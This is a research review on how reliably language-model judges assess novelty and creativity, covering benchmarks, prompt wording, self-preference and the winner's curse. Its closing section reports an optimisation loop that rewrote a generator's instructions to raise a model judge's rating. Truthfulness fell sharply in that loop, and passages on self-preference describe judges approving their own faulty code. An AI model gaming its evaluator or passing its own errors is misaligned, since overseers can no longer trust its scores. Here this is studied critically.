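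A second contrast set contained 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea. The researchers assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the top human ones. To check this, a computer-science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had failed to get 25 of these pairs right. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This is one person's opinion, and the assumption could still be wrong for up to about 10% of pairs, but the result suggests that most of the judge's apparent errors on these pairs were real.

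The professor's verdict seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which reviewers rated generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the human ideas in the two tests were very different. Si and colleagues gave their writers ten days, and 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers placed it only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The generated ideas were the ones the program ranked highest out of thousands. The newer test compared a model's single attempt with some of the best-received papers at a leading conference. Whether experts prefer human ideas depends on which human ideas they see, so a judge that marked down anything from a machine would agree with them only some of the time.

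The judges saw only abstracts, from which a model had removed experimental results. In the pointwise test, they had to say whether an idea was novel enough for a leading conference. Sternlicht and colleagues report the F1 score, which for each class of ideas is

F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m),

where c is the number of ideas that the judge correctly put in the class, f is the number it wrongly put there, and m is the number it missed. Averaging F1 over the two classes gives the macro-F1, shown below as a percentage. Guessing would give about 50.

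| Judge | Human ideas only | Human and generated ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 |

All six judges did better than guessing, and the best did much better. Their training data ended before the submission deadline, so they could not have memorised the reviewers' opinions. These are the most encouraging results for model judges of research ideas, and they are probably more relevant to current systems than the near-chance scores of the 2024 models.

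The test also gave judges clues that they would not have in a search. The human ideas came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings, so a judge could score well by recognising good research in general. In the set with generated ideas, every generated idea was on the less novel side, so a judge that only detected machine-written ideas would have scored 100. The six scores cannot show how much the judges relied on this.

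Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, kept the ideas in between. Their benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical ratings for novelty. They discarded papers whose ratings differed by more than one point, averaged each remaining paper's ratings and converted the averages to a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means that all aspects of the idea already exist, and a 5 means that it may open up new directions. Judges received a summary of each idea with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, and had to give a score and explain it.

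None of the seven models correctly identified any idea in the lowest class. They mostly answered 3 or 4 and rarely got a 2 or a 5 right. GPT-5 did best overall, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 across the five classes, but choosing scores at random would give about 18.5. The models' scores were off by about one point on average. Answering 3 for every idea would have been off by 0.86 points, less than the 0.93 of the two best models, though Schopf and Färber consider the models' scores fairly close.

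The zero for the lowest class is based on only 15 test ideas, so it is a rough estimate. The wording of the scale may also have contributed to it. ICLR's reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together on a different scale, and Schopf and Färber wrote the new descriptions afterwards. A paper with the lowest ratings may well contain something new that its reviewers considered insignificant, and a judge that took "all aspects already exist" literally would be right not to give it a 1.

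A judge that avoids extreme scores may still be able to tell ideas apart. If it rated every dull idea 3 and every original one 4, it would do badly on this benchmark, but a program could use it by setting the threshold between the two. Neither F1 nor the average error measures whether the judges rank the ideas correctly. On this evidence, though, a program that took the scale literally and discarded only ideas rated 1 would keep almost all the ideas it should discard.

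The models' explanations were better than their scores. They contained most of the reviewers' arguments and rarely contained claims that the supplied texts did not support, although another model did this checking. A judge can therefore list the right similarities to earlier work and still call an idea "somewhat novel", so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the score is right.

Newer judges can also be too strict. In Sternlicht and colleagues' human-only test, GPT-5.4 rejected novel ideas more often than it approved unoriginal ones. The standard prompt included warnings, such as not to give credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. Deleting these warnings raised GPT-5.4's score from 66.6 to 76.6 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9. A judge's strictness depends partly on its prompt, and the best prompt for one model can be a poor one for another.

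### Changing the wording of a comparison

Pairwise judging needs no threshold. Sternlicht and colleagues paired each top human idea with a less novel one from the same research area and asked which was more novel. They asked six times per pair, three in each order, and counted an even split as a tie. In the figures below, a tie counts as half a correct answer, so random guessing would score 50%.

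When both ideas came from humans, each of the six judges was right between 80% and 87% of the time. When the less novel idea was generated, five judges did worse, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 80% to 57%, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 88%. Developers often validate a judge on human papers and then use it on generated ideas. Here, that would have hidden large differences between judges that looked similarly accurate on human ideas.

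The researchers also tried three short prompts in place of the standard one, each of which a developer might reasonably use. In the first, they told the judge that reviewers at a leading conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was judged novel. In the second, they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. In the third, they told the judge that the reviewers had found one idea more novel than the other, and asked which. The table gives the results for pairs of one human idea and one generated idea.

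| Judge | Standard prompt | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" | "Which was judged more novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 66% | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 96% | 77% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 83% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 84% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 95% | 46% | 63% |

Every judge did better when the prompt mentioned that reviewers had judged one idea novel. Without that sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 95% to below chance, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so GPT-5.4 made mistakes whether or not the human ideas are more novel. Differences in writing style don't explain the changes. The prompts had similar effects after the researchers had a model rewrite all the ideas as plain research plans, and some prompts changed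 even more verdicts.

The prompt that scored best may be a poor choice for developers. It asks the judge to predict what conference reviewers said. It worked best on pairs in which only one idea came from a paper they could have reviewed, so a judge might have succeeded by looking for the idea that resembled a real submission. When both ideas came from humans, the prompt improved no judge by more than about one point over the standard prompt. Asking what reviewers said also makes little sense for an artifact that no conference would review, such as a task for a simulated robot.

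Testing only on human pairs can also miss how sensitive a judge is to its prompt. Removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score on these pairs by only about 7 points, so a developer who compared the two prompts this way would have had little warning of the collapse on generated ideas. With the bare question, Claude Opus 4.6 tied on 36% of the human pairs, up from less than 1% with the standard prompt. In those ties its answers did not consistently favour either idea, and a program that accepted a single answer would not detect this.

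The prompt's wording can even change which of two idea-generating systems looks better. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without assuming that either model's ideas were more novel. With the standard prompt, the Sonnet judge preferred Opus's idea in 38% of the pairs. When the prompt mentioned that reviewers had judged one of the ideas novel, it preferred Opus's idea in 67%. Ties count against Opus in these figures, which may explain part of the change. Results were steadier in a similar comparison of two GPT models, but across both comparisons, changing the prompt altered between 13% and 57% of a judge's verdicts. When a developer reports that a new system produces more novel ideas, the result may therefore depend on how the judge was prompted.

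### More literature and more reasoning

An obvious way to improve poor judgments of novelty is to show the judge more of the existing literature. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five abstracts of related papers for each idea. For single ideas, this changed macro-F1 by between −2 and +6 points. For pairs that included a generated idea, it raised the scores of two of the Claude judges by about 11 points and changed the other four judges' scores by at most about 4 points in either direction.

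The researchers examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the abstracts and wrong with them. In one, reviewers had praised an idea for combining two known mathematical tools. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 classed the tools as known but their combination as new. When given papers that introduced each tool separately, it rejected the idea as a direct combination of existing tools.

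The opposite also happened. One model-generated proposal was to learn representations of taste and smell by linking them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. The judge first called this a broad composition of known components, which matched the label. When the prompt included five abstracts, none of which covered the entire combination, the judge called the proposal novel. It had looked for a single paper that contained everything instead of using its knowledge of the field. The prompt made this more likely by defining novelty relative to the papers provided.

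These ten cases are examples of retrieval misleading a judge, and they don't measure how often that happens. GPT-5.4's overall score on that test rose slightly with the abstracts, from 70.5 to 72.5. To see whether better search would help more, the researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches and a very large reasoning budget. It cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and its macro-F1 of 78 was 11 points lower. The AI Scientist's novelty check, which repeatedly searches the literature, also did worse than a simple prompt to the same model.

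More reasoning made little difference to most judges. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered performance on single ideas by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4 improved by 6. This is surprising if judging novelty mainly means carefully comparing an idea with everything the model knows. The judges' errors may come less from missed facts than from how they decide whether a known similarity matters. This would fit the explanations in RINoBench, which contained the right arguments but led to the wrong scores.

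### How far away are these ideas?

The research ideas in these tests are fairly close to familiar work. They are all about computer science, and nearly all the judges were given ordinary English abstracts or summaries. Some ideas are newer than the judges' training data and some were generated by a model, but these differences move them only slightly away from that data. A model's first attempt at an idea may even be closer to its training data than a good human idea is, because the model tends to write what is typical.

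RINoBench involves even less distance. Its papers and their reviews were public years before GPT-5 appeared, yet GPT-5 scored no better than random choice, so distance can't be the main reason it failed. Even if judges become less reliable as a search moves away from familiar work, some are already unreliable before it does.

Sternlicht and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the effect of distance from training data, because it compares judgments of human and generated ideas. When the judges moved from human to generated ideas, five of the six became worse at comparing pairs, by 5 to 23 points. But four of the six improved at judging single ideas, and the other two hardly changed. If the generated ideas had just been too unfamiliar, both kinds of judgment should have suffered. The researchers also replaced Sonnet 4.5's ideas with those of other models, and ideas from GPT-5 misled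 the judges about as much as ideas from the newer GPT-5.4. Changing the source of the ideas probably also changes their quality, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of distance.

None of these studies reports how judges' agreement with people changes with an artifact's distance from the training data, or with the number of generations a search has run. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether judges get steadily worse, or how quickly.

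The results may also understate how well models can judge in some searches. A model that misjudges a paper's originality may still recognise a trivial variation on a task when the prompt includes similar tasks from the archive. But it would also have to judge whether a new task is worthwhile. Only the follow-up by Si and colleagues tested ideas by carrying them out.

To test this directly, researchers could save artifacts from many stages of a search and have experts and model judges compare them in pairs, without knowing which stage they came from. They would also need to measure how much the experts agree with each other at every stage. Otherwise, when a judge and the experts often disagreed, researchers couldn't tell whether the experts knew what was good and the judge didn't, or whether nobody knew. In the 2024 study, both the best judge and the human reviewers did much worse on untested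 ideas than on finished papers.

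## Which styles do model judges favour?

Some of the disagreement between judges and experts may come from how an idea is written. A style bias is a change of verdict when the form of an artifact changes but its content does not. To isolate one, researchers can rewrite the same ideas in a different style and have the judge score both versions. If s(i, A) and s(i, B) are the scores of idea i in styles A and B, then over n ideas

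style effect = (1/n) · [(s(1, B) − s(1, A)) + … + (s(n, B) − s(n, A))].

The quality of the ideas cancels out because the formula compares each idea only with itself. The researchers also have to check that the rewriting didn't change the content, and to score some unchanged texts twice, since a judge's scores vary even for the same text. Sternlicht and colleagues used this kind of rewriting to rule out style as the reason their judges were sensitive to prompts. Much of the other research compares a judge's own writing with text by others, so form and quality vary together.

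### Recognition and predictability

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those of people and other models. The models weren't told who had written each summary, but all three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained some versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and others on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels. The better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

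This correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. When the researchers added labels and swapped them, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model judges with people, using conversations in which people had voted for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The study measures self-preference as the difference between these rates, 0.52. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 cases. If its answers really were better nearly every time, many of the 278 votes against it may have been careless, and a fair judge would often have disagreed with those votes too.

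Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the cause was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable, as it usually does with its own. Most of the judges they tested chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. For a given gap in perplexity, most of these judges showed about the same preference whether or not they had written one of the answers. They couldn't test GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

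For an open-ended search, it matters which explanation is right. If judges favour text they recognise as their own, a developer can avoid the problem by using a different model as the judge. If they favour predictable text, a different model trained on similar writing will have much the same bias, which will affect unfamiliar artifacts whoever made them.

Perplexity can explain only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in log perplexity and a judge's preference, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation. The judge was also biased towards English. At the same difference in perplexity, it chose an English answer more often when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

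### What remains after controlling for quality

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer looks biased, but it may just be guessing. If a question was too hard for the model to answer, it may also be too hard for the model to judge, and a judge that tossed a coin would choose its own wrong answer half the time. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. The better answer stays the same, and

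self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer).

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control and found that uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those methods had measured. In the news summaries, the bias reversed. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summary with an average probability of 47% on one set of articles and 49% on the other, compared with 70% and 67% for another model's inferior summary. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

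*Beyond the Surface* (2025), another of the four studies, had already tried to separate bias from quality by subtracting reference verdicts from the judge's scores. On its tasks, the control for guessing reduced the measured bias by 68% to 83%, but some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers. On a general-knowledge test, for example, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's.

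Most of these judges are now old. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then scored every selection without knowing which model had made it. Because they all chose from the same sentences, no judge could favour its own phrasing. But a simple program could still identify the model behind half of the selections, compared with a tenth by chance.

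Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. But in an analysis of all ten judges that allowed the bias to vary between them, a judge's bias was typically about half a point above or below the average.

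Self-preference can also be large when the right answer is beyond dispute. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether computer code would pass particular tests, which a program could verify. They measured

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

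Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, the value that means no self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio probably compares a modest error rate with a tiny one. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, which was not distinguishable from 1.

Style may have little to do with the result for code. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it checks it. In a search, this would have the same effect as a bias, because the model would approve its own mistakes.

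### Changing only the label

Chae and colleagues also showed each judge the same selections twice, once labelled as the judge's own and once as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points out of seven, and originality scores by 0.53, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label, and lower scores with the "other" label, than they gave with no label.

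The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals written by the ten models and rewritten in a uniform style by another model. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale and lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. These shifts are small, but some systems make authorship obvious to the judge. The first AI Scientist, for example, had the model rate each idea as part of proposing it.

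### Creative writing

Chae and colleagues control for quality using the judges' own scores. If all the models share a taste that people don't, this control will count that taste as quality. Researchers need human ratings to detect such a shared taste.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories that people posted on Reddit and 100 written by five recent models. A group of 115 people and one model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. The table gives the average ratings.

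| Quality | Human stories, rated by people | AI stories, rated by people | Human stories, rated by the judge | AI stories, rated by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The differences here are all statistically significant in the judge's ratings, but none are in the people's. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and originality, so a program could not have used those scores to choose among them. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge, Llama 3.3, had not written any of the stories. It seems to have favoured machine prose in general, and switching to a different judge model would not fix that.

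The comparison with people has several weaknesses. More than 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian or English. Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading Gemini's wording. This may have hidden differences in style that the judge could detect in the English versions. The two groups of stories were also written from different prompts, and Llama 3.3 is older than the judges in Chae and colleagues' study.

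The judge's ranking of the human-written stories was only weakly related to the human raters' ranking. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the average human rating was unreliable, and even a good judge could not have matched it closely.

The judge also seemed to rate creativity differently from people. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, or richness of detail, while people's were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. Longer stories have more room for detail, so the judge may favour length, but the study did not vary length separately.

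A panel of three newer models had mixed results when judging creative analogies and blends of concepts. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) found that the majority of the panel agreed with a human rater on 66% of 150 judgments. Agreement was 75% when the panel was unanimous, which implies that it was about 50% when the panel was split. These figures compare the panel with the taste of one person, who co-wrote the study.

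### The average verdict and the spread of verdicts

People disagree about what is interesting, so a model could match their average rating without matching the spread of their ratings. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tested both. In the study, 63 people with some college mathematics rated competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest. Twelve models rated the same 18 problems, most of them 20 times each.

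The models' average ratings matched people's fairly well. The squared correlation between them ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group. Part of this agreement may come from easy contrasts, since the set included "What is 28 + 13?" as a control.

To compare the spread, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. For two sorted lists of n ratings, x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, it is

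distance = (1/n) · [|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|].

Suppose five people rate a problem 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a model rates it 60 five times. The averages are identical, but the distance between the two sets of ratings is 24. In the study, the distance between halves of the human group was 9.5. The distance between GPT-5's ratings and the human ratings was 21.2. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, came close to the human figure, with 12.4.

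One model's repeated answers unsurprisingly vary less than the answers of many people, but a search that relies on one judge applies that narrow taste to everything. A problem that a few people love and most find dull gets a mediocre average rating. A judge that reproduces the average will discard it, whereas on Picbreeder those few people could have kept working on it.

The models' ratings of interest also tracked their ratings of difficulty more closely than the participants' did. The squared correlation between the two ratings was 0.47 for the average participant and at least 0.9 for models that reason at length before answering. A search guided by such a model might produce harder and harder problems without making them more interesting.

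It is unclear whether model judges also match people's average ratings on problems that models wrote. Mishra and colleagues had another group of people rate some of these problems without telling them where the problems came from. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.34 (0.11 when squared), which was not statistically significant. The models that had matched people best on human-written problems did not match them better than other models did on the generated ones. The p-value implies a sample of only about two dozen problems, which is too small to rule out a much stronger correlation.

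### Unfamiliar wording and claims of novelty

A judge that rewards predictable text will tend to reject artifacts with unusual wording or notation. The most direct evidence comes from Tutone and colleagues, who found that the less predictable a story was to their judge, the lower the judge tended to score its novelty and originality, although one would expect original stories to be harder to predict. People also rated less predictable stories slightly lower, and some unpredictable writing is bad, so part of the penalty may be reasonable.

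The pattern did not appear among the AI stories alone, which are the closest to what a search would produce. But the judge gave those stories nearly identical scores, so the test had little chance of detecting it.

Chae and colleagues' blind test is evidence against a broader bias towards the familiar. Each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet on average the judges did not favour their own selections. The penalty may therefore apply more to unfamiliar wording than to unfamiliar ideas.

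A judge can also make the opposite mistake and approve a familiar idea because its description uses words that suggest novelty. The evidence for this is less direct. Experts had noticed that generated research questions imitated the form of a research gap, but those questions differed from the authors' own questions in content as well as wording. The label experiments held content constant and showed that a few words can raise a novelty score, but those words described who had made the artifact, not whether it was new.

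Researchers could test this bias by taking ideas that experts know to be old and ideas they consider new, and writing each both plainly and with claims of originality. If the judge scored old ideas with these claims above new ideas written plainly, its verdicts would depend more on wording than on content.

The two biases can also reinforce each other. Phrases such as "a new paradigm" are common enough for a language model to predict easily. Together, the biases could lead a model judge to overrate a familiar idea described in such phrases and underrate a new idea written in an odd style.

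### How a small bias accumulates

A bias that hardly matters in a single evaluation can take over an archive. Suppose that a search starts with equal numbers of polished and plain artifacts of the same quality, and that its judge accepts 55% of the polished ones and 50% of the plain ones. In each round, the new proposals have the same mix of styles as the artifacts accepted in the previous round. The ratio of polished to plain is then multiplied by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 every time, so after t rounds

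polished / plain = 1.1ᵗ.

| Rounds | Share of polished artifacts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 99% |

After a single use of the judge, polished artifacts would make up 52% of those accepted instead of 50%. Even a test for the bias with 200 artifacts in each style could easily miss it, because the judge would accept about 110 polished and 100 plain ones, a difference that chance often produces. Random errors that affect both styles equally don't accumulate in this way, because they don't consistently push the archive in one direction.

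The speed of this drift depends on which artifacts the search imitates. If it keeps everything and draws equally on the whole archive, old plain artifacts continue to influence new proposals. Polished artifacts then increase by about 1.1% for every 1% increase in plain ones, so the plain ones have to multiply a thousandfold before the polished ones outnumber them two to one. A search that starts mostly from recent or top-rated artifacts will drift faster. The Picbreeder replication favoured such starting points, and a few motifs kept recurring in its archives, though stylistic bias is only one possible cause.

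Tutone and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which models train on text that other models have approved, but they did not test it. The example above also assumes that new artifacts inherit the style of old ones and that nothing else favours plain artifacts. If plain artifacts were better in some way the judge could detect, it might accept them more often, which would slow or reverse the drift.

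## Can a search exploit its judge's errors?

A search can exploit even a judge with no bias towards any style. Every judge overrates some artifacts and underrates others, and a search that keeps the highest-scored artifacts mostly keeps ones the judge overrated. This happens even if the search isn't designed to target the judge's errors. Similarly, if an employer hires the best interviewee out of a thousand, that person is probably good but probably also had a good day. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives several definitions, including the gap between the winner's estimated value and its true value.

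### The size of the overestimate

Suppose that a judge's score is an artifact's worth plus an error. Worth follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation e, and is independent of worth. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + e²). The highest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so if the search keeps the best of 1,000 artifacts,

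winner's expected score = 3.24 · √(1 + e²).

Worth accounts for 1 part in 1 + e² of the variation in scores. With normal distributions, the same fraction of any score is on average real, and therefore

winner's expected worth = 3.24 / √(1 + e²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected worth | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
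| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

A judge might have an error of 1 on familiar artifacts and 2 on unfamiliar ones. The winning unfamiliar artifact scores much higher but is worth less, so a developer who saw only the scores would think the search had improved as it moved away from familiar work.

The two kinds of artifact can also compete in one pool. If the 1,000 artifacts are half familiar and half unfamiliar, and both halves are equally good, then on average about 9.7 of the ten highest-scored artifacts will be unfamiliar. The scores of unfamiliar artifacts are more spread out, so more of them are extremely high. Those ten artifacts are worth about 1.1 on average. Taking the five highest-scored artifacts from each half instead would raise the average to about 1.5.

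*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for job and college applicants. It proves that, in a model like this one, selecting the same share of each group always raises the expected quality of the people selected. A developer who knew both error sizes could do better still by dividing familiar scores by 2 and unfamiliar scores by 5, which gives the best estimate of each artifact's worth. The top ten would then be worth about 1.7 on average, but about 9.7 of them would be familiar. An open-ended search that corrected its scores this way would hardly ever move beyond familiar artifacts.

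The imbalance also depends on what share of candidates the search keeps. Emelianov and colleagues show that when a selector keeps more than half of the candidates, the group with the noisier scores is underrepresented instead. The first AI Scientist's literature check passed 84% of ideas. With the error sizes above, a filter with that pass rate would reject about 21% of unfamiliar artifacts but only 11% of familiar ones. A judge that favours unfamiliar artifacts when the search keeps only a few candidates can therefore penalise them when it keeps most.

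### When the assumptions fail

So far we have assumed that the judge is unbiased, but it may underrate unfamiliar artifacts on average, for instance because of their odd wording. The table shows how this bias changes the mixed pool.

| Average underrating of unfamiliar artifacts | Unfamiliar artifacts in the top ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 |

A balanced archive is no evidence that the judge rates unfamiliar work accurately. When the judge underrates unfamiliar artifacts by 2, the top ten looks balanced, but the unfamiliar winners are worth only about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.9 for the familiar ones. This is because the unfamiliar winners needed large errors in their favor to overcome the underrating. The judge would also leave out about nine in ten of the best 1% of unfamiliar artifacts, compared with about seven in ten of the best 1% of familiar ones.

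A judge's errors may also be correlated. If it overrates one artifact, it will probably overrate near-copies too, and the group could then take most of the top ten.

Normal errors are the most optimistic assumption, since they imply that a more intensive search always finds a better winner, even if the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. Suppose instead that the ordinary error has a standard deviation of 1, but one artifact in 1,000 also has a flaw that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its worth. The best of 10 artifacts has an expected worth of about 1.1, and the best of 100 about 1.6. The best of 1,000 has only about 1.0, because the pool contains at least one flawed artifact 63% of the time, and a flawed artifact always wins. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved were artifacts of this kind.

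A judge with such a weakness can still do well on an ordinary test because the flaw is rare. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model's predictions are accurate on average, but the option the model rates highest has a true value of zero. The model's prediction for that option is about equal to the true value of the best option. Optimisation led to a choice in a region where the model had little data, and an open-ended search is meant to explore such regions.

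### The winner's curse in real loops

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the overestimate in a search over prompts. A language model rewrites its own instructions for a task, such as classifying questions or solving school maths problems. In each round it writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the result on 600 questions not used in the search.

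When the loop used the same 16 questions throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. For single rounds, Hu and Tang used a formula like the one above, with an extra term for errors that the four versions share. It predicted the size of the winner's curse fairly well, but it was too optimistic when a few rewrites were disastrous and the normal distribution did not fit.

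These errors come from using too few questions, so adding questions reduces them. Asking a model judge again does not correct its systematic errors in the same way.

### An early search that asked people

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first searches in which a language model did all the judging and people then checked the results. The search evolved short texts, including opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. At each step, one model wrote a new text similar to a few from the archive. A second model judged whether the text was good or fitted the topic, and the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no" determined the text's quality score.

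The second model also sorted the texts. For example, it classified each story as romance or horror, and the probabilities of the two labels placed the story in one of 20 bins between them. A new text entered the archive if its bin was empty or if it scored higher than the text already there. This method, called quality-diversity search, looks for the best example of each kind instead of the single best one overall.

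Six people, all coauthors or colleagues, then rated texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them rated each text. The averages below cover three writing tasks, with about 15 texts per method.

| Method | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| Writing from three fixed examples, with no search | 4.13 |
| The same, with the examples in random order | 3.50 |
| Writing from a growing pool, with no scores | 3.30 |
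| Search for the highest quality score | 3.53 |
| Quality-diversity search | 3.90 |

Quality-diversity search clearly beat the other methods on the model's own measure, which adds up the best quality score in every bin. When people supplied both the ratings and the categories, its lead over writing from fixed examples without any search almost disappeared (0.772 against 0.767). People liked the texts from the search for quality alone less than those written from fixed examples. With so few texts per method, these differences may be due to chance.

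Human ratings generally rose with the model's quality score, but not for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search found phrasings that the model rated highly but people did not. Probabilities so close to 1 may instead carry little information, whether or not a search selected the texts. To separate these explanations, the researchers could compare texts from the search with equally high-scoring texts that no search selected.

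The choice of judge mattered. In a further test, the researchers scored the texts by the similarity of their embeddings instead of asking a model about quality. People gave the resulting texts average ratings of 1.3 to 2.3 across four versions of the search, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 when a model judged quality. This test used even smaller samples, with five texts per version.

### Rewriting instructions to please a judge

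A search that only selects among outputs leaves the generator unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes selection from revising the generator's instructions and training it, which both change the generator. Either change can make the kinds of output that a judge overrates more common, so the search no longer relies on chance to produce them.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested revised instructions for generating claims about the design and settings of small neural networks. A typical claim is that changing one part of a network helps less when another part is missing. A program could check whether each claim was true using published tables of the performance of every network in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 rated sets of claims for novelty and quality, and another copy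 of it repeatedly revised the instructions to raise the total rating.

The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%, depending on the generator and the set of tables. In one case, the average rating rose from 8.2 to 10.0 out of 20 while the share of true claims fell from 90% to 42%. The new instructions had banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the types most often true. On one of the two sets of tables, the remaining type of claim also became much less accurate.

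A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the new claims as more novel but lower in quality. Its total, which added the two scores, hardly changed and so hid the problem. The instructions came from a single optimisation run, which can't show how often this happens. Truth is also only part of what makes a claim worthwhile, and nobody asked people whether they found these claims interesting.

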